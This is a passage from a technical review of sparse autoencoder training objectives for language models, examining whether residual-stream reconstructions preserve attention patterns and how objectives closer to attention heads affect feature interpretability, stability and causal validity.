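This short phase reduced the increase in cross-entropy by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40, 80 or 160 active features, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat fully end-to-end ones in about half the time. With 20 active features, they did worse and had not finished converging. With 160, training on squared error alone roughly matched or slightly beat end-to-end training. Scores on tests of feature quality were mixed.

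Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on the KL divergence alone. The cross-entropy was virtually the same as with both terms, but the squared error was much worse. Keeping the squared-error term therefore barely reduces prediction quality, and it rules out many of the unfamiliar activations that would lead to the same output. That makes the combined loss safer for studying heads, although it has no term for attention either.

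### Adapting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the SAE fixed and change the model around it. They add a small trainable correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to each weight matrix in the attention layers and MLPs. Training minimizes the KL divergence between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE in place. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30 to 55% of the cross-entropy gap for a range of SAEs on Gemma 2 models.

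Adapting the model was also fast. On Gemma-2-2B, the adapted model reached a cross-entropy of 2.57 after 12 hours, including the time to train the SAE, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. An ordinary SAE with the same number of active features never got below 2.60. On Llama-3.2-1B, end-to-end training was slower than adaptation but eventually reached a lower cross-entropy.

Chen and colleagues tested the changed-pathway objection on 500,000 tokens. With the SAE in place, the adapted model's later activations were on average slightly closer to the original model's than the unadapted model's were. This is reassuring about the stream as a whole, but it doesn't show that each head attends as before. The effect of adaptation also varied a lot across tokens, and it made the loss worse on 37% of them.

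A more basic drawback for research on heads is that adaptation changes W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, so a breakdown of attention scores in the adapted model describes the adapted heads, not the original ones. The change may be concentrated where it matters most, in the layer right after the SAE, whose heads are the first to read the reconstruction. Adapting only that layer gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all later layers. However, this also adapted the layer's MLP, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from attention.

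The gains from the two approaches overlap. Karvonen found that small trainable layers placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of the improvement from fine-tuning, but added little to an SAE that he had already fine-tuned. Even a rank-2 correction to the SAE's own weights achieved more than half of the improvement. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a simple, easily corrected error. If so, correcting it could produce much of the gain in cross-entropy without improving the features, and could leave most errors in attention unchanged.

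### Newer releases and methods

Large collections of SAEs still rely mainly on squared error. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a small selection with a version of Karvonen's loss that has an adjustable weight for the KL term, but they don't report these SAEs separately in their main evaluations. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the usual combination of reconstruction and sparsity.

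Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, pass information about the output backwards one layer at a time. They first train a sparse code in the last layer to preserve the model's predictions. They then train a code in the preceding layer to predict the last layer's active features, and repeat this for each earlier layer. The KL divergence averaged 0.048 over eight models, against 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. Training took about 1.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE and less than half as long as end-to-end training.

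For attention, how they measured this is more informative than the small improvement. They predicted the residual stream after a layer from the stream before it, then replaced the actual stream with the prediction. According to their formulas, the prediction for each token uses only that token's own stream, so it can't compute what the layer's heads would have added from other tokens. If bypassing a layer's heads does so little harm on average, a low KL divergence is weak evidence that the heads in any one layer work as before.

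### A loss on the next attention layer

A middle course would be to follow the reconstruction only as far as the next attention layer. The SAE reconstructs the residual stream, and the layer's own frozen normalisation and weights turn the reconstruction into attention patterns Â_h and head outputs ĥ_h. The loss compares both with the originals:

L = Σ_h D_KL(A_h ‖ Â_h) + μ Σ_h ‖h_h − ĥ_h‖² + ν ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

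with an average over tokens, and with μ, ν and λ as adjustable weights.

The pattern term penalizes errors in where each head attends, and the output term penalizes errors in what it writes. Because the loss compares heads one by one, one head's error can't cancel another's. In the "Mary" example, both heads would add to the loss even though their sum is right. The ordinary squared error can have a small weight, but the weight shouldn't be zero, because this term protects information that this layer's heads don't use but the MLP or later layers need. For example, an SAE in layer 6 has to keep what the name movers will read several layers later. One could use the KL divergence of the final prediction for this purpose instead, though this takes more compute.

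The attention part of the loss would take little compute. One attention layer of GPT-2 small has about 2.4 million weights, compared with about 81 million in everything from layer 6 to the output and about 71 million in an SAE with 46,080 features. Researchers could store the activations once and reuse them for several SAEs, but they would have to keep the activations from each text together because an attention pattern depends on all the earlier tokens.

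No published SAE appears to have been trained this way, but several methods come close. The dictionaries that Wynroe and Sharkey trained on attention patterns output queries and keys instead of a reconstructed stream, so they don't describe what the heads move or what the MLP reads. Jermyn and colleagues trained an attention replacement layer to match the original layer's outputs but not its attention patterns, although some variants had a penalty that favoured sparse patterns.

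*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the training objective, meant to preserve the results of simple readouts, and tests it on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The researchers fit these readouts separately to the original activations and to the reconstructions, so the method's guarantee doesn't extend to the model's own later weights. A newly fitted readout can adjust if information moves to a different direction, but a head's W_Q and W_K can't, so the head could fail to use information that the reconstruction still contains.

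## Whether residual-stream reconstructions preserve attention in practice

Objectives built around attention heads are worth using only if ordinary SAE errors disturb attention. The algebra shows that they can, but a single head in GPT-2 small is insensitive to most directions of the residual stream, so the errors might lie mostly in directions that don't affect it. The evidence so far is indirect because most experiments have measured the model's predictions, not its attention patterns.

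### SAE errors against random errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He used public residual-stream SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features each, and 2 million tokens of text in sequences of 128. He replaced the residual stream at one layer with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random vector equally far from the true activation. The reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector, depending on the layer, measured by average KL divergence. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

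A random error is equally likely to point in any direction, so its average effect reflects the model's average sensitivity over all 768 directions. The ratios therefore show that SAE errors lie disproportionately in directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. For small errors, the KL divergence grows with the square of the error's length, so a random error would have to be about 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as an SAE error to increase it by the same amount.

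Gurnee tested some simple explanations for the gap in the residual stream. Shrunken feature activations did not account for it, and neither did a few extreme tokens, since the whole distribution of KL divergences was higher. Errors at many tokens might have reinforced one another, so he also replaced the activation at a single token, and the reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage as a random vector. For each of several tokens, he then drew 500 random vectors. Many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random vector, and many others were far worse.

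These results don't show that the damage occurs in attention, because the reconstructed stream also feeds the MLPs and carries the error forward to the final prediction. The single-token version gives slightly more specific evidence, because an error at one token can affect the prediction made at the next token only if some head attends back to it. The gap was also more than twofold at the next token, except when Gurnee replaced the stream just before the last layer. So attention carried some of the extra damage, but the heads might have attended to the wrong tokens or read the wrong content from the right ones. An MLP could also have amplified the error before any head read it.

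The attention-output SAEs are even less informative about where heads attend. They reconstruct what a layer's heads have already computed, so their errors can't change that layer's attention patterns.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed Gurnee's result but questioned the comparison, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whereas his random errors were equally likely to point in any direction. They tried two more realistic kinds of error, one along the difference between two real activations from other tokens and the other along the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. Both changed the model's predictions much more than Gurnee's random errors did. In layer 6, the errors with matched covariance changed the predictions almost as much as the SAE reconstructions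 did, though the gap varied considerably between layers.

The correction helps explain the damage but doesn't reduce it, and it may mean that SAE errors disrupt attention more than random errors would. An error in a random direction has, on average, only about 8% of its squared length in the 64 dimensions that determine a given head's keys. An error that resembles the difference between two real activations lies in directions that distinguish tokens from one another, and the softmax responds to those differences. Neither experiment measured whether more than 8% of the squared length of SAE errors lies in the dimensions that heads read.

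Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations further along the error directions of end-to-end SAEs. The KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. The training objective can thus move errors, at least up to a certain size, into directions that matter less for the output. It might also be possible to move errors into directions that matter less for attention.

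### Errors that recur

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAE errors are surprisingly predictable. For public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, they used linear regression to predict each error from the activation being reconstructed. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vectors, depending on the SAE. It did even better at predicting their squared length, typically explaining 70% to 95% of the variance. This predictability matters for attention because unpredictable noise would partly cancel when a head averages over many tokens.

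This has a simple consequence for attention. Suppose the error in the normalised stream is e = B x, with the same matrix B for every token. Leaving out biases and the unpredictable part of the error, the score after splicing is

ŝ = x_q^T (I + B)^T W_QK (I + B) x_k / √d_head

The SAE has the same effect as changing the head's weights from W_QK to (I + B)^T W_QK (I + B). If the SAE recovers only half of the stream's component along a direction that matters in the query, and half along the matching direction in the key, their contribution to the score falls to a quarter. This would happen on every text, so averaging over more text would not remove it. Engels and colleagues measured how the errors affect cross-entropy but did not look for such changes in individual heads.

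A larger dictionary may not solve the problem. Engels and colleagues found that large and small SAEs mostly reconstruct the same tokens poorly. In the middle layers they examined, with the number of active features held fixed, the part of the error that a linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew. Both this part and the linearly predictable part raised the cross-entropy roughly in proportion to their size.

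Reconstruction errors can also depend on the length of a text. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gurnee used were released with a reported cross-entropy below 3.6 with a reconstruction in place, compared with about 3.3 for the unmodified model. Another researcher measured 6.45 for the SAE at layer 1 and 4.38 for the one at layer 7. The discrepancy disappeared when both measurements used sequences of at most 128 tokens, the length on which the SAEs were trained. SAEs for Pythia-70M did not have this problem. The GPT-2 SAEs probably failed on longer sequences because they were never trained on the position information that GPT-2 adds to the stream at later tokens. This would especially affect heads that rely on position, such as previous-token heads.

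The few huge activations that can inflate variance explained lie mostly along a single direction of the stream. They are linked to attention sinks, tokens that attract heavy attention regardless of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside this direction unexplained. These SAEs copied the dominant direction almost perfectly. Such an SAE could plausibly preserve a head's attention to the sink while disturbing how the head distributes attention among the other tokens. Setting the dominant direction aside during training and adding it back afterwards reduced the damage to the model by up to 44% at the same sparsity, so some of the neglected variance matters.

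Explained variance can rank SAEs in the wrong order. *ReSAE* (2026) subtracts the linearly predictable part of an activation before training an SAE on the rest. On Pythia-1.4B, the resulting SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's cross-entropy better when reconstructions replaced activations at several layers at once.

More evidence comes from a task in which heads have to carry information between tokens. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must ignore the nearer noun. They split activations throughout each model into SAE features and error terms. About 100 of these components in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the models' performance. But replacing the error terms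 of the residual-stream SAEs with their averages severely disrupted the model, while doing the same for the SAEs on attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

The residual-stream errors therefore contain information that the task needs. But this intervention affects many layers at once, so it overstates the damage from a single SAE. It also doesn't separate information that determines where heads attend from information that heads move or that the MLPs use.

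### Mary, John and Martha

In the online discussion of the GPT-2 SAE release, a commenter described a small experiment on one head's attention pattern. The commenter reconstructed the residual stream from only the k most active features and checked where the head attended. With the original stream, the head attended to "Mary" and not to "John". Three features were enough to preserve this pattern, but more were needed when the commenter replaced "John" with "Martha".

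The softmax may explain this, because any contribution the two keys share cancels. "Mary" and "Martha" are both first names, usually women's, and both begin with "Mar". A feature for any of these properties would raise both scores by about the same amount, so the head would need more specific features to distinguish the names. If those features are less active than the general ones, a reconstruction that keeps only the strongest features drops the specific ones first. Squared error is similarly biased toward preserving the stronger features.

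This suggests that fine distinctions fail before coarse ones, but it's very thin evidence. The comment doesn't give attention weights or the number of features the second pair required, and it mentions no other heads or name pairs. Discarding all but a few features is also a much harsher intervention than splicing in a full reconstruction, which might separate Mary from Martha easily. A proper test would compare the full reconstruction with the original stream on many pairs of names of varying similarity.

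### SAEs inside the indirect-object circuit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied indirect object identification much more thoroughly in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. Their SAEs reconstructed activations inside attention heads rather than the residual stream: the queries, keys, values and attention-weighted averages of values in the 26 heads that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified.

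For comparison, the researchers built dictionaries by hand. They described each prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for an attribute value, such as "the repeated name is John", was the average activation over all prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. They reconstructed each activation by adding the features for the prompt's three attribute values to the overall average. They computed the features from 20,000 prompts and tested them on sentences with a different template.

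Splicing in reconstructions from these simple dictionaries preserved most of the logit difference between the two names. The researchers could also edit an attribute by subtracting one feature and adding another. In more than 80% of cases, the model then made the same prediction as it did with activations from a prompt that had the new attribute.

The hand-built features also described attention sparsely. In one name-mover head in layer 10, most pairs of query and key features contributed almost nothing to the score. The exceptions each matched one kind of information with itself: the repeated name, the position, and, more surprisingly, the other name. The last interaction was negative, so this head mainly used position to choose between the names. So three active features can be enough to describe a head's query, at least on a narrow task with known attributes.

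The SAEs did worse, especially those trained on general text:

| Dictionary | Training data | Features per dictionary | Active features | Result on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 20,000 task prompts, with labels | About 500 | 3 | Good reconstructions, one-feature edits |
| Task SAE | 20,000 task prompts | 1,024 | Mostly under 25 | Clearly worse reconstructions, partial control with 2 to 6 feature changes |
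| General SAE | 250 million activations from web text | 8,192 | Mostly 2 to 12 | Worse still, often 32 or more feature changes needed |

Successful edits with the general SAEs sometimes replaced almost the entire reconstruction. The general SAEs gave about as much control as task SAEs with feature directions left at their random starting values, even though many of the general SAEs' features matched names or positions and had roles that agreed with the known functions of the heads.

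Squared error can miss information that affects the model's output, as the queries of the name-mover head in layer 10 show. These queries contain both the repeated and the non-repeated name, and removing either one changed the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the task SAEs often learned a feature for almost all of the 216 possible non-repeated names, but they never learned clear features for more than 22 of the repeated names. The hand-built features for the repeated names were only slightly shorter on average than those for the non-repeated names. When the researchers weakened the non-repeated name in the queries, the SAE found more features for the repeated one.

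Makelov and colleagues call this occlusion. It's the closest evidence yet that an SAE can miss a signal a head uses because another signal is larger. It also shows that reconstructing the queries instead of the residual stream doesn't solve the problem by itself if the loss is still squared error. The signal may survive without a dedicated feature, though, since several less interpretable features could still reconstruct the name.

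It is uncertain how far these results apply to residual-stream SAEs. A query SAE reconstructs only 64 numbers and can ignore everything that W_Q discards, which should make reconstruction easier. But the general SAEs were fairly weak. They recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss, measured against replacing activations with their average, and 20% to 90% of their features were dead. The researchers did not tune them exhaustively and measured success mainly by the model's choice of name, which other heads can preserve when a name mover fails. The results are good evidence that these SAEs lose information the circuit uses, but they don't show how much a good residual-stream SAE would change the heads' attention patterns.

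### Testing queries, keys and values separately

A more direct experiment would use the residual-stream reconstruction for only one of a head's inputs at a time. The researcher would run the model normally up to a given layer, then compute the head's query, key or value from the reconstruction and leave the other two unchanged. The MLP and the rest of the stream would also keep their original activations.

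| Computed from the reconstruction | What can change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Query only | Attention from the current token | Pattern KL and head-output error |
| Keys only | Attention to each available token | Pattern KL and head-output error |
| Query and keys | Attention, including the effect of both errors together | Pattern KL and head-output error |
| Values only | The information moved, with attention fixed | Head-output error |

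Pattern KL is D_KL(A ‖ Â), and the head-output error is ‖ĥ − h‖² divided by ‖h‖². A third measure is the error's share of the score. Since adding the same amount to every score has no effect, it makes sense to compute this from the gap between the token the head attends to most, j, and a rival token, l:

error share = 1 − (ŝ_j − ŝ_l) / (s_j − s_l)

If the gap is 2.0 with the original queries and keys and 1.5 with the reconstructed ones, the error terms account for 25% of it. The reconstruction reduces the ratio of attention on j to attention on l from 7.4 to 4.5. The error terms' share is negative when the reconstruction widens the gap, so shares should be averaged in a way that keeps positive and negative values from canceling.

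The attention sink needs separate treatment. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token (the sink), 8% to A and 2% to B, and the reconstruction swaps the weights of A and B. The pattern KL is only 0.08, but it rises to 0.83 if the first token is left out and the other two weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The average KL over ordinary text could therefore be low even if the head usually picked the wrong token whenever it attended to something other than the sink.

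The experiment should also include random errors of the same length as the SAE errors, some with no preferred direction and some with the covariance of real activations. These would show whether SAE errors are unusually harmful to attention or just large. Finally, adding the changed head output to the otherwise original stream and running the remaining layers would show whether the change affects predictions.

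The results would help decide which objective to use. If the queries and keys caused large errors, a loss on scores or patterns would be preferable. If most of the damage came through the values, a loss on head outputs would make more sense. If all the splices did little harm but the full reconstruction still hurt predictions, the cause would probably be the MLPs or an accumulation of small errors, and a loss on a single head would help little. The answer could differ between heads. Induction heads and name movers are the obvious ones to test first because they depend on specific matches.

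No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run this experiment on residual-stream SAEs. Liu and Deng measured how removing individual features changes attention, but they left the reconstruction error in the stream. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) omits the error term from its analysis. Yan and colleagues compared a rebuilt attention pattern with the original head's, but they approximated the model's weights, not its activations. The experiment would require no new training, since public SAEs exist for every layer of GPT-2 small.

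## Whether objectives closer to the head give more interpretable features

A dictionary can reproduce a head's attention accurately and still have features that nobody understands. "Interpretable" can mean three things here: a person or a language model can describe when a feature is active, removing the feature changes the model's behaviour as the description predicts, or retraining the dictionary from a different random initialisation finds the feature again.

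A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with its initial random weights. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well, but few features reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAEs with other random seeds.

### Features trained on attention patterns

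Wynroe and Sharkey found the same key feature behind both the name mover and the copy-suppression head in layer 10. It was active on names and, oddly, most active on the last token of names that span several tokens. More than one query feature matched it. One was active on prepositions and conjunctions, another on titles that a name should follow. The name mover responded more strongly to some of these than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggest that this may be why GPT-2 has several apparently redundant name movers, each specialising in different contexts for looking up a name.

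Some randomly chosen pairs also made sense. For example, a query feature for months matched a key feature for numbers that might be the day. Many other features and pairs were extremely opaque, though Wynroe and Sharkey don't say how many. They also warn that it is easy to see a false pattern in the examples that activate a feature most. The risk is greater for a pair, because interpreting it requires a plausible reading of both features and the link between them.

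Features can be easy to interpret even when the overall fit is poor. Jermyn and colleagues had trouble reproducing attention patterns with one-to-one pairs of query and key features, but the induction features they found were mostly easy to interpret. Some performed induction only on surnames, on words for directions, or on syllables starting with C or K.

### Dense features

Wynroe and Sharkey's features were active on far more tokens than those of residual-stream SAEs. Each dictionary started with 2,400 features, of which 80 to 95% died, leaving roughly 120 to 480. Since 14 to 20 were active per token, the average live feature must have been active on between 3 and 17% of tokens, compared with about 0.3% in Braun and colleagues' ordinary SAE for layer 6. This looks worrying because superposition works only if few features are active at once.

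One of the densest query features seemed meaningless from the texts that activated it. Its strongest partners in the table of feature pairs included a key feature that was active only on the beginning-of-text token. The query feature apparently makes several heads attend to that token. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head must attend somewhere even when no token is useful to it, and its attention often goes to the first token. A feature that effectively switches heads off in this way would have to be active often.

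Other work supports the view that dense features can be real. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the subspace that an SAE's dense features span and retrained. Far fewer dense features appeared, which suggests that they reflect the residual stream rather than an accident of training. The researchers linked some dense features to position, parts of speech and the entropy of the model's predictions.

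Gao and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs for GPT-2 small also repeatedly learn the same few dense features. The two densest, active on about 40% and 35% of tokens, track how late or early a token is in the text. Another, active on about 30%, has its largest value at the first token. Its values elsewhere are much smaller and look uninterpretable. Gao and colleagues suspect that these smaller values are interference from other directions. So a dense feature can represent something real and still be active on many tokens where that thing is absent.

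### Dead features

Wynroe and Sharkey see two plausible explanations for the high proportion of dead features. Attention in a layer of GPT-2 may depend on only a few hundred features, which would make the rest of the dictionary unnecessary, or training may have failed to make use of the dictionary.

In favour of the first explanation, the number of surviving features barely changed when they varied the dictionary size and learning rate, which usually affect it considerably. Braun and colleagues, for example, could reduce the number of live features in their SAEs by raising the learning rate, with only slight worsening of L0 or cross-entropy. Jermyn and colleagues' experiments on single heads also ended with about a thousand useful features, whatever the dictionary size.

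But Wynroe and Sharkey did not use resampling, a standard way of reviving dead features, so all their runs may have had the same flaw. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put the share of dead features in poorly tuned SAEs at up to 10 to 50%, so 80 to 95% is high even for a poorly tuned SAE. In the attention-output SAEs of Wang, Ge and colleagues, better starting directions and a different optimizer eliminated nearly all dead features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* describes features that are inactive at the start but revive when competing features shrink, so the final number of dead features depends on how training unfolds.

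The L0.5 sparsity penalty may have contributed. It pushes an activation of 0.01 towards zero ten times as hard as an activation of 1, so a feature that starts out weak may disappear before it becomes useful.

So the count of live features is a poor estimate of how many features attention needs. A better test would be to revive the dead features and check whether the attention patterns become more accurate at the same L0. If they didn't, the first explanation would be much more convincing.

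### Ordinary SAE features moved by attention

Jermyn and colleagues' test, described earlier, also provides the most direct comparison of interpretability between ordinary SAE features and features learned jointly with their movement. The test used one encoder with two decoders. One decoder reconstructed activations, and the other moved each feature between tokens through a single head. Only the reconstruction task could change the encoder.

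The resulting features fitted the layer better only at very low L0 and were substantially harder to interpret than those of a multi-token transcoder with the same single-head restriction, whose encoder learned from the attention task. Many attended broadly across the text or mixed several unrelated meanings.

This is evidence for training on attention, but part of the difficulty may come from considering only one head. For example, an SAE feature might be active on first names, and several heads might move that information for different purposes. The feature is clear at the token where it is active, but its movement can look vague when studied through a single head. The experiment therefore shows that SAE features are poor units for describing what a head moves, but not that the features themselves are unclear.

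In a second comparison, Jermyn and colleagues took ordinary SAE features and, for each text, moved each feature through whichever head moved it most. Features from a regular multi-token transcoder looked somewhat cleaner, "but not hugely so". Limiting each feature to one head put the SAE at a disadvantage, but choosing that head separately for each text gave it an advantage the transcoder lacked. The gap was smaller than in the first experiment, which fits the idea that using a fixed head caused some of the trouble there. The team did not try moving SAE features through all heads at once, which would be the fairest comparison.

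The researchers made both judgements by inspecting features themselves, without scoring them. The transcoders also learned to predict a layer's output using the model's own attention patterns, so their clearer features are not evidence that training on queries, keys or patterns makes features easier to interpret.

### Automated scores

Automated scoring allows larger comparisons. Braun and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo five texts on which a feature was highly active and asked it to explain the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other highly active examples. They scored about 200 features per SAE, comparing ordinary SAEs with end-to-end SAEs whose loss also included later-layer terms. Positive numbers in the table mean that the end-to-end features scored higher, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

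| Layer of GPT-2 small | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

When both SAEs preserved the model's predictions about equally well, the end-to-end features scored higher for interpretability in two of the three layers. The ordinary SAEs needed about twice as many active features to preserve predictions that well, and the difference in scores disappeared when both SAEs had a similar number of active features (L0). The higher scores therefore seem to come from needing fewer active features. At similar L0, the end-to-end SAEs still disturbed predictions less, with no measurable loss of interpretability.

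The researchers also found that in layer 6, the ordinary SAE had separate features for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "posted by" and "killed by", while the end-to-end SAE had broader ones. Broader features are easier to survey, but they may be less suited to a study of attention if any head treats these phrases differently. The end-to-end SAE was sometimes more fine-grained. One group of features that mostly marked the start of a new text contained 48 of its features and only 2 from the ordinary SAE.

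He, Wang and colleagues claim that Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) is as interpretable as SAEs trained on attention outputs. They scored 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features for each layer of Pythia-160M, once from the texts with the highest activations and once from the earlier tokens that contributed to those activations. Of the 24 comparisons, Lorsa won 6, lost 3 and tied 15. If the two methods were equally good, a 6–3 split or a more lopsided one would occur about half the time, so the result gives no reason to prefer either. It also doesn't test whether moving closer to the head helps, because both methods reconstruct the same output.

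Scores for both methods fell in deeper layers. He, Wang and colleagues suggest that later features may mix more meanings, or that automated scoring works poorly on dependencies between distant tokens. The second possibility matters more here because much of what attention does is move information over long distances.

### Token meanings and attention

Liu and Deng give another reason to distrust description-based scores for attention. They call a feature semantic if the tokens it promotes in the output, or those it responds to in the input, form a coherent group, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in their Gemma-2 SAEs were semantic by the output criterion. When a language model classified the token groups without access to these labels, its classifications mostly matched them.

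Liu and Deng then measured how strongly each feature could take part in the next layer's attention by adding up its ten largest scores with other features in every head. In most layers of Gemma-2, semantic features scored lower than the rest, and the gap was wider among the features with the highest scores. The later layers of Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, but in its early layers, features tied to input tokens could score higher than the others. They suggest that recognising incoming tokens and passing them on takes a lot of attention at that stage.

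The two groups overlap heavily. The measure uses scores before the softmax, so a query feature that raises every key's score equally gets a high total without changing where the head attends. "Semantic" also has a narrow meaning here. The "correct answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are easy to describe but might not promote any coherent group of tokens.

Even so, the finding suggests how automated scores could be biased. The usual method shows a language model the text around a feature's activations. A query feature may be more usefully described by what it makes a head attend to, which can be hundreds of tokens away. For example, Wynroe and Sharkey's feature for attending to the first token made sense only once they looked at the feature it was paired with.

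A dictionary could then get a lower average score just because it contains more attention features. Suppose token-like features score 0.8 and all others 0.5. A dictionary with 25% token-like features averages about 0.58, and one with 10% averages 0.53, even though no individual feature is harder to understand. In the early layers of a model like Llama, the bias could be in the opposite direction. No one has measured its size, so it doesn't justify dismissing low scores. A fairer test would show the scorer both the query feature and the key feature, and ask it to predict which tokens attend to which.

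### Whether retraining finds the same features

In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features.

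Feature stability depends heavily on sparsity and also on the type of SAE. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* reports that about 64% of features were stable when 64 were active per token, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, an SAE with an L1 penalty had 81% stable features at an L0 of 62, though it reconstructed activations less accurately than the TopK SAE. A comparison of objectives therefore has to keep sparsity and SAE type constant.

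Braun and colleagues' comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the objective, since all their SAEs used an L1 penalty. Two ordinary SAEs trained from different seeds learned similar features, as did two end-to-end SAEs that were also trained to reconstruct later-layer activations, but pure end-to-end SAEs did not. The likely cause is the looser objective of the pure version.

A loss on attention patterns also leaves much of the reconstruction free, so it might have the same problem. Wynroe and Sharkey found that the number of live features was consistent between runs, but they don't report whether the features themselves were the same. A check for this should compare encoder directions as well as output directions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization (2026)* counts a feature as shared only if both match.

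Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that changed between runs spanned nearly the same subspace each time, and that they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable features. They reproduced this in a synthetic example with 32 dimensions. SAEs reliably found 80 features spread over the whole space, but 20 features confined to a plane each had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. They suggest that the low-dimensional outputs of attention layers may be one reason many features end up sharing a few dimensions.

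This could be a particular problem for dictionaries fitted to a single head, whose queries and keys have only 64 dimensions in GPT-2 small. A dictionary might find the same subspace in every run, such as the one Lee and colleagues linked to an object's identity, but divide it into different features each time. Researchers would then do better to interpret the subspace as a whole.

### Features as causal units

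Researchers have recently been cautious about treating any SAE feature as a unit of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues recommend describing an SAE's features as one valid approximation among several, and testing each feature. Removing a feature should remove the behaviour attributed to it, activating it alone should produce that behaviour, and neither change should affect much else.

A feature can fail these tests even if its direction is almost perfect. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a small synthetic model with known features. In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features that the model represented well had a close match, but two of the matches were never active when the corresponding feature was present. In both cases, two of the model's features pointed in opposite directions, and the SAE had learned a single direction for the pair, with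 an encoder that responded only to the positive side. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, far too few to estimate how common the problem is. One of the seven was never active.

Such a feature would mislead a study of attention. Its direction might fit a head's W_QK perfectly, so an analysis of the weights would identify it as important. But QK attribution multiplies each term by the feature's activation, so the feature would contribute nothing on a real text, and attribution would assign its apparent role to other features or to the error term.

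Liu and Deng's interventions are more encouraging, because they confirmed predictions for features of both kinds. Removing a semantic feature changed the score of its associated output token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a non-semantic feature active at the same token. Removing features that the weights had linked to attention changed the attention patterns, as described earlier, so a feature without a clear token meaning can still have a predictable effect.

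The best causal evidence about what makes heads attend comes from dictionaries trained without regard to attention. Kamath and colleagues changed features for aunts, colours and correct answers in the queries or keys of particular heads, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers changed as expected. For dictionaries closer to the head, the evidence is limited to scattered cases. In one, removing a key-vector feature stopped the induction head Farrell studied in a two-layer model from completing "Dursley". Wynroe and Sharkey did not test their interpretations of single features by removing those features. Features trained on attention may well be the better causal units, but hardly anyone has yet run the kind of test on them that ordinary SAE features have passed in a few cases.
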